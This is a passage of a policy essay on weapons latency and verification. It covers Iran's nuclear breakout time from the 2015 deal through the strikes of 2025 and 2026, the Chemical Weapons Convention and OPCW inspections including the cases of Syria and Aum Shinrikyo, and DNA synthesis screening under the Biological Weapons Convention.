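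The deal fixed part of that response in advance. A government that accused Iran of a serious breach could take its complaint to the Security Council after about 35 days of talks. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the old UN sanctions lifted, or they came back. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them, whereas Baruch had wanted in 1946 to remove the veto over punishment. If inspectors noticed a violation after one month, sanctions could return soon after the end of the third. That would leave almost nine months before Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, during which the sanctions could hurt or governments could try something else. With the breakout time Iran had before the deal, sanctions would have returned at about the moment it had enough.

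A figure of one year was also easy to explain. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure helped in "selling it politically" and became a way to judge the whole agreement.

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from three months to a year, but this hardly changed how soon Iran could build a first bomb. American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that the other steps towards a weapon would take about a year and that Iran could work on them while it enriched uranium. With a breakout time of three months, however, Iran could have spent nine months on the other steps in secret before beginning the enrichment, which inspectors could see. With a breakout time of a year, it would have had to start enriching at the beginning, so the deal increased the warning before a first bomb from about three months to about a year.

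### How a year became a week

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying with it. Iran kept to the limits for another year. From July 2019 the IAEA found it exceeding them one after another, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, including the inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. It began enriching to 60% two months later. The Biden administration tried to bring both countries back into the deal, but Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024).

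Iran's breakout time shortened because its growing stock of 20% and 60% uranium reduced the enrichment work remaining, and newer centrifuges did that work faster. Fordow, where the deal had banned enrichment, became the main source of 60% uranium. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours negotiated limits, reports in *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* that Fordow produced 166 kg of it in the last quarter before the 2025 strikes, against 19 kg at Natanz. In March 2022, a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put it at "probably less than one week".

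State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had resumed its obligations under the deal, its breakout time would have risen but stayed below the original twelve months, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former official of the National Intelligence Council, explained in 2021 that without that experience, Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. Iran could ship its uranium abroad and take its new centrifuges apart, but its engineers would still know how to build and run them.

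Other governments would have had to demand tighter limits than in 2015, and probably offer Iran more in return, to restore the full year of breakout time. This is part of the case for demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether, which Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called a red line in June 2025. Even if Iran stopped completely, it would keep the skill, though it would have to rebuild its plants before enriching again. It acquired much of this tacit knowledge through practice while inspectors recorded the results. A later agreement could therefore offset the harm done in the years after 2018 but not undo it.

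### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over an old investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, first striking Natanz and assassinating leading nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) points out that neither country presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

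Estimates of the damage differed widely. An early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at perhaps a few months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. These figures partly measure different things. Rebuilding three large plants could take years, but a government could make enough material for one bomb without them, especially if it still has uranium enriched to 60%.

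The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. In May, Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that two months of the new war had not changed US intelligence agencies' estimate of how long Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb and build one. The estimate had been three to six months until the strikes of June 2025 lengthened it to between nine months and a year.

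The second campaign is weak evidence about what bombing can achieve against nuclear sites, because it mostly hit conventional forces, government buildings and industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), satellite images from the first days showed damage at the entrances to Natanz but none to buildings that held nuclear material.

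The American estimates of the past decade fall into two series, and public debate has often mixed them up.

| Date | Time to a bomb's worth of material | Time to a finished bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Deal in force, from 2016 | at least 1 year | about 1 year |
| Spring 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year |
| Just before the strikes of June 2025 | probably less than 1 week | 3–6 months |
| After those strikes, and again in May 2026 | no public estimate | 9 months to 1 year |

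The fall in the last column between 2022 and 2025 may reflect real progress in Iran or just different assumptions. In 2023, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, already spoke of "several months" for a finished weapon, but he did not state his assumptions.

### What the inspectors can no longer see

When the IAEA last measured Iran's uranium stock, in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. By mid-November 2026 it had gone unchecked for seventeen months, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Most of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran's foreign minister says the country's enriched uranium is under rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it. Nobody outside Iran can confirm this, and Grossi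 said soon after the strikes that Iran had probably moved some of its highly enriched uranium to protect it.

In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had spared. In September 2026 they inspected the Bushehr power station. They have not visited any of the bombed sites. Iran says it cannot admit them safely while the United States threatens further attacks.

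Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Inspectors' records of Iran's centrifuges are also incomplete, and this gap predates the war. After inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021, they counted machines only when Iran installed them, and Iran could make them faster than it was installing them. The Arms Control Association describes a worst case in which Iran has already moved some advanced centrifuges and some of the 60% uranium to a small hidden site. Its breakout time would then be only weeks. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed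 enrichment, which makes that case less likely. But American officials now rely almost entirely on spies and satellites to judge this, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

### Whether breakout time was the right measure

Critics of the deal argued that a government determined to build a bomb would not make the material in plants that inspectors were watching. The US government had also judged that Iran was more likely to use secret sites, although the one-year estimate covered only declared ones. Iran had begun both Natanz and Fordow in secret, and outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009. The critics' argument is sound against the estimate but weaker against the deal, which included monitoring of uranium mills and centrifuge workshops to make secret production difficult, though not impossible, since a centrifuge plant can be small and hard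 to detect. Still, neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production. The argument has become stronger since 2021 because Iran withdrew from the monitoring of mills and workshops.

A second, opposite complaint was that officials made Iran sound closer to a bomb than it was by so often quoting a breakout time of a week. That figure did not include the time needed to build a weapon. IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a workable weapon design nor a suitable system for detonating one. The Arms Control Association thought Iran would need months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a missile warhead.

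The negotiators still had a good reason to count material, because enriched uranium is the chokepoint. Inspectors can weigh and seal it, and they know where the plants are, while a team working on explosives can use an ordinary building and leave little for outsiders to notice. A long breakout time puts the delay in the part of the work that others can watch. The months Iran would still need after producing the material give other governments much less opportunity to respond, because they might not know that those months had begun.

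The deal's technical design had little to do with its collapse. The deal gave other governments a year to respond if Iran cheated, but it had no comparable protection against US withdrawal. Supporters can fairly say that Iran complied for more than three years and that the deal failed because of a political choice. Opponents can fairly reply that a rule one election can end was never a solid barrier, and that the limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire in January 2026 anyway. A restriction that leaves a country close to the threshold needs the continued support of every important party, and Iran could return to enrichment much faster than the others could rebuild an agreement.

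The other parties to the deal also made poor use of their warning. Iran's breaches from 2019 were gradual and public, but Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions until August 2025, six years after the first breach and two months after the bombing. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts that the United States had tried and failed to trigger it in 2020, after leaving the deal. By the time the sanctions returned, Iran's breakout time had fallen to less than a week, so the 65-day procedure for restoring them was too slow to prevent a breakout.

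That mismatch is the best argument for the strikes. If a country can produce material for a weapon faster than others can respond, they must either act before it breaks out or accept that they may be too late. Acting early means they will sometimes attack a country that had not decided to build a weapon. Iran had been at the threshold for more than a year without crossing it, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach found signs that latency protects countries from attack, but Iran's nearness to a bomb helped cause the strikes.

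### What inspection and force each bought

The deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least twelve, and kept it there for about three and a half years. The other governments also learned how much uranium Iran had and where it was. In exchange, they eased sanctions and accepted some enrichment on Iranian soil.

The bombing of June 2025 added about six months to the time Iran would need for a finished weapon, if the intelligence estimates are right. That would put Iran about a year from a bomb, almost where it had been under the deal. But the year under the deal began when inspectors saw something wrong, and now nobody can be sure of noticing when it begins. The bombing lengthened the breakout time, but it also lengthened the time needed to detect a violation, by an unknown amount. In the worst case, the time left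 to respond is shorter than it was before the attack. The outcome may be better than that, because the bombing removed large plants that inspectors could only monitor, and Iran seems not to have enriched any uranium since. Bombing could not remove Iran's expertise, however, and even after Israel killed at least 14 scientists in 2025, Grossi judged that Iran had the industrial and technical ability to rebuild.

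Military strikes may also have changed what Iran wants. The Arms Control Association warned in July 2025 that the strikes could strengthen the argument in Tehran for building a bomb as a deterrent. Iran has not confirmed this so far, and in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States it repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. A month later, American analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

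AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the June memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Diluting the 60% material to 3.67% would raise the enrichment work needed for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium about fifteenfold, from 4.5 units to 69. Iran could later enrich it again, but with few working centrifuges that could take a long time. The memorandum collapsed soon after the US and Iran agreed on it. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that Russia and China can veto any new penalty.

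By October it was unclear whether Washington still insisted on zero enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). In November Iran was reportedly studying new proposals on its nuclear programme, which Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) took as a sign of renewed interest in talks. By early December the talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Any new limit on Iran's stockpile would require inspectors to first find the uranium and measure it again.

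## Chemical weapons: a ban on something many factories could make

Chemical weapons have no chokepoint comparable to the enriched uranium that inspectors monitored in Iran. Chlorine and phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, are now ordinary industrial products. A country with a modern chemical industry already has much of the equipment and many of the trained people needed to make deadlier agents. Still, 193 states have joined a treaty that bans them from having chemical weapons, and most appear to comply.

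### Two bans without inspectors

Governments first banned gas weapons before any army had used them in a modern war. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, 27 countries signed a declaration against them, according to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*. The text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covers projectiles "the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It bound its members only in wars with one another, and it would lapse if an outsider joined the fighting. There were no provisions for inspections or penalties.

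On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. Because the gas came from cylinders, Germany could argue that it had fired no projectile. Both sides soon used gas shells anyway, and by 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers.

The ban could hardly have come earlier, yet Germany needed only a few months to plan and carry out the attack at Ypres, because its dye makers already produced chlorine in bulk. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later, in September 1915. The declaration did not restrict the factories, which had kept growing for reasons unrelated to war.

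The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poisonous gas in war, no matter how an army delivered it. It did not ban possession. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against a country that used it first or had not joined, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and the major powers kept stocks in order to retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, although all three had ratified the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

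### How the Chemical Weapons Convention polices an ordinary industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its negotiators could not ban the equipment used to make them, so they defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine to treat water, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented. But it requires inspectors to judge intentions, which the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have avoided.

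The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. It uses three lists, called schedules, to help decide where to inspect. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, describes how the lists differ.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
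| Schedule 1 | Poisons with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals useful for weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale trade | Some chemicals used in inks and flame retardants | Declaration, and inspection of the larger sites |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals useful for weapons that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declaration, and inspection of a sample of sites |
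| Other plants | Factories that make unlisted chemicals but might be able to make weapons | Many makers of ordinary organic chemicals | Declaration, and inspection of a sample of sites |

Governments declare their own sites and activities each year. For 2023, 88 states had something to declare, and 68 declared it on time (OPCW, 2025). Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries' industries a reason to support joining. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries formed in 1985 after Iraq's gas attacks, adds export controls. These measures can slow a buyer down, but too many companies make the ingredients for anyone to control them as tightly as enriched uranium.

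The plants in the last row of the table are the weak point. More than 4,000 of them are open to inspection. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic, and assigned 130 of them to these plants. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the OPCW met the overall target in 2024. At 130 inspections a year, the average plant would be visited about once in thirty years. If a government secretly converted one and ran it for a year, the chance of a routine visit during that year would be about 3%. The OPCW favours plants whose equipment would suit weapons work, which raises that chance somewhat, but inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than a day. Such visits can discourage cheating, but they cannot provide the kind of warning that daily access to Natanz did.

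The negotiators meant challenge inspections to fill the gap. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within twelve hours of the request, can block it. Inspectors should then be inside the site within about five days, whereas Iran could have delayed them for up to 24 days. Yet according to the OPCW, no state has ever requested one. Governments have reasons to hold back. A request can reveal what their spies know, the accused country may ask for an inspection in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, a country that cheated successfully will look innocent.

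The convention has done much better at getting rid of declared stocks. In July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that eight countries had declared. Fourteen countries had also declared 97 production plants, and they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, notes that the destruction was much more difficult and costly than expected because of the need to protect people and the environment. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections of weapons and their destruction, and 4,891 inspections of industry.

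These totals leave out whatever governments did not declare and anything held by the four states that had not joined by September 2025: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified. South Korea has estimated North Korea's stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes.

### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin

On 20 March 1995, two years before the convention came into force, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. The sect had killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the previous June.

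Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum's. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained chemists, and legal protection as a registered religion. It spent about $30 million on its chemical programme and built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as intended, and neighbours complained about fumes from the compound. When a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that police had found traces of sarin near the compound, the sect destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, its chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch for the subway attack. The impurity and the crude method of release probably saved many lives.

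Aum had enough money and chemists to kill people with sarin, but not to produce it on the scale its leaders wanted. This suggests that tacit knowledge still mattered, even for a weapon more than fifty years old. Terrorists also had easier ways to kill. In 2004, ten ordinary bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people, at a tiny fraction of the cost of Aum's sarin program.

Japan's police had months of warning but responded poorly, partly because making sarin was not yet a specific crime. The convention now requires each member to apply the ban to its own citizens, which lets police act while a group is still making a weapon. Some countries have not passed the necessary laws. Of the 24 states in the UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, the OPCW counted 14 with full legislation, five with partial legislation and five with none. Two of the five with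 none are outside the convention.

### Syria, inside and outside the treaty

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and in September Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention under a US-Russian plan. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all the declared material had been destroyed.

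The attacks continued. Sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and government helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine, which no treaty could have removed from the country. UN and OPCW investigators blamed government forces for sarin and chlorine attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and its ally Russia denied the accusations.

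The main difficulty was stopping these attacks, since investigators could confirm many of them from samples and witnesses. From 2014, OPCW staff also doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Assad. The United States fired missiles at Syrian military sites in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, without ending the chemical programme. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. The government took none of the required steps, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, which Newsday describes as the first sanction of this kind against any member.

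Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited more than 20 of the sites by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Nineteen of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open. The search also came too late for 75 undeclared cylinders, which had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

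Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, an article for Syria's state news agency, reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and the bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun. Syria then also declared another production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the find "a momentous discovery". In July 2026 the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to DW. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed since 2014. In November the OPCW's head spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical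 Weapons*, 2026).

Disarmament in 2013 and 2014 probably saved lives, since no later attack in Syria killed as many people as Ghouta. But the Syrian government hid some of its weapons for more than a decade, even though inspectors were suspicious and visited repeatedly, and they found the bombs only after the government had lost power.

### Poisonings and recent wars

An assassin needs far less poison than an army and can keep it where no industrial inspector would look. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. North Korea has never joined the convention. Russia has, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that it had destroyed its entire declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury,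 England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Soviet chemists had developed. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed the Russian state. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with another Novichok agent. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks.

The Novichok agents were not on the treaty's schedules in 2018. Members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first such change in the treaty's history. Using them as a weapon was already illegal, because the ban depends on the purpose a chemical is meant for. The omission had affected only what countries had to declare and where inspectors would look.

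In Ukraine the dispute is mostly about milder chemicals. The convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it in war. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but it did not say who had used it. The United States had already accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In 2025 it also accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in that country's civil war. Russia and Sudan deny the accusations.

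OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) calls the growing number of allegations a great concern and reminds members that OPCW staff cannot open an investigation on their own. A government has to request one, so a victim without influential allies may wait a long time for an official finding.

### Why most states comply

Being able to make chemical weapons does not mean a country will make them, or the convention would have failed long ago. Eighty-eight states reported relevant facilities or activities for 2023, but only eight have ever declared a stockpile. Many of the 88, though not all, could quickly make a nerve agent. Their restraint has several possible explanations, some of which depend much more than others on how close a country is to the threshold.

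One explanation is that chemical weapons are of little use against a prepared army. Gas caused only about 1% of soldiers' deaths in the First World War, despite enormous effort, because both sides quickly issued masks. Protective clothing slows the defender's soldiers, but it slows the attacker's too, and a modern army can usually do more damage with explosives. This explanation fits wars between well-equipped states, but not Iraq's use of gas against poorly protected Iranian infantry, or its use in Syria, where gas could sink into the cellars in which people sheltered from shelling.

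A weapon's military value does not depend on its breakout time, but it affects how much breakout time other countries need to respond. Responding to a nuclear breakout may take months of sanctions or a bombing campaign, while an army threatened with gas can take masks out of storage. A country that broke the ban would need hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent to affect a large war, and its opponents could protect their soldiers in much less time than it would take to produce that much. The enforcement condition is therefore easier to meet for chemical weapons, at least between armies. Civilians seldom have masks, and the ban has protected them least.

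Fear of retaliation fits much of the record of chemical weapons use before 1997. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. The victims in Ethiopia, China, Yemen and Iran could not retaliate with gas when the attacks began. Being near the threshold can therefore help the ban, because a victim with a chemical industry can soon make its own gas, as Britain did within five months in 1915. Members of the convention have given up that option, but they can threaten to respond with conventional weapons or sanctions. Neither threat depends on how quickly anyone can make gas. Assad's record suggests that such threats only partly worked.

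Stigma is harder to measure. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as applying an older customary ban on poison to one kind of weapon, so gas was stigmatized before anyone used it in shells. Governments accused of using it almost always deny it, which suggests that they expect consequences for admitting it. A sceptic could answer that countries with little need for a weapon can easily condemn it.

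The better test of the taboo is a case in which gas would have been useful and retaliation was unlikely. American officers considered using it against Japanese garrisons dug into caves on Pacific islands, when Japan could have done little to retaliate against American forces. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but President Roosevelt had called such weapons inhumane, and he kept his promise not to use them first. One leader's decision cannot show how strong the taboo is in general, but low military value and fear of retaliation explain that decision poorly. Kemp's hope that nuclear weapons will one day cause similar revulsion rests on this kind of restraint, which does not weaken as chemical plants spread.

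Of these explanations, verified destruction depends most on how far a country is from having usable weapons. A government with filled shells in a depot can use them within hours. One that has destroyed its shells and production plants must rebuild both and retrain people, which would take months and perhaps years on a military scale. Destruction also makes stigma and retaliation more effective, because a country has less reason to keep gas as a deterrent if it believes its rivals have none. Members of the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, must rely much more on trust that their rivals are unarmed. But destroying stocks does little to stop an intelligence service from keeping a few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory, or to prevent the misuse of chlorine, which waterworks will always need.

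## Biological weapons and the spread of DNA synthesis

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether its members comply. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, and nearly 190 countries have joined. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. What counts as a weapon depends on the owner's purpose, as in the later chemical treaty, so a laboratory may still grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine.

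### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers considered them unreliable, because germs take days to make anyone ill and their effect depends on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments settled for a treaty without inspections, partly because they thought they were giving up little.

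A handful of UN staff in Geneva organise meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention's members and collect yearly declarations about laboratories, which many members do not send. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2022, when it made allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down its request for an investigation.

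From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets without catching cheats. The talks ended without a protocol. In 2022, members set up a working group that took up verification again.

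The American objection had some force, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The best evidence against the objection comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors noticed imports of far more nutrient for growing bacteria than the country's hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological agents. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed after Iraq lost a war, and the 2001 draft offered much weaker ones.

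### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention but broke it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people at their height and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some American scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the plant. Proof of a Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment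 that did not fit their hosts' explanations. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. In 1994 a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

More than seventeen years passed between the signing and Pasechnik's defection. No plausible breakout time is that long, so the enforcement condition was not met, no matter how far the Soviet Union was from a weapon in 1972. Once they knew of the Soviet programme, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev mostly in private, partly to avoid weakening him while the Cold War was ending. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US State Department still judged in 2024 that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

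Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States was cheating too. Mutual inspections might have weakened that belief, but a government that planned to cheat had little reason to agree to inspections.

### How the threshold came closer

The Soviet programme needed institutes, production plants and collections of dangerous germs. Since then, reading and writing DNA, the molecule that carries an organism's genetic instructions, has become far cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of reading one human genome at about $95 million in 2001, under $1,500 by the end of 2015 and about $500 in 2022. Writing DNA means assembling it chemically from a sequence stored on a computer. According to Rob Carlson, a biotechnology industry analyst, the price of a synthetic gene fell from around $10 per base pair, or genetic "letter", in 2000 to less than 10 cents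 in 2017, which cut the cost of a 1,000-letter gene from about $10,000 to less than $100. Prices have fallen more slowly since.

Scientists have used these tools to recreate viruses without starting from a natural sample. In 2002 an American team announced that it had made poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the event that showed gene synthesis could be used for both good and harm. In 2005 US government scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. Swiss researchers recreated the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of its appearance in early 2020, before many laboratories could get a sample.

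All four teams had peaceful aims, such as better vaccines. Their work weakened an older control, which was to lock up the few existing samples of a dangerous virus. But it did not put a weapon within everyone's reach, because the teams were experienced virologists in well-equipped laboratories, and turning a virus in a dish into a weapon still requires a way to produce, store and spread it.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could bring the threshold closer again. Most laboratories still order DNA from specialist companies, which can see what their customers order, but a laboratory with its own synthesizer doesn't need to place an order.

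### Screening as a chokepoint

Germs grow and occur in nature, so no material in biology is as easy to count and guard as enriched uranium. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast with nuclear controls and concludes that skill is one of the main barriers to making biological weapons. Screening DNA orders is meant to add another. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates suspicious orders. Most customers hardly notice the screening, but a would-be attacker who places an order risks alerting the police.

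According to Epstein and colleagues, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for gene-synthesis companies to use voluntarily. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. But a voluntary system puts companies that screen at a disadvantage, because they pay for staff and software and may lose customers to companies that skip the checks. Researchers who have tested screening in practice have also found gaps in it.

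The US government first attached conditions to its research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, records that the April 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after his deadline.

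The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The software's operators must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop synthesizers must block any job that approved software has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

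The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it probably would not cover a terrorist. It could still stop one if suppliers choose to screen every customer instead of running two systems, but nothing obliges them to. NTI also notes that a future president can revise the policy and that NIST's part in it depends on funding. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays two further worries from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The rule for benchtop machines covers only new ones, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse, and biologists can alter organisms without synthetic DNA.

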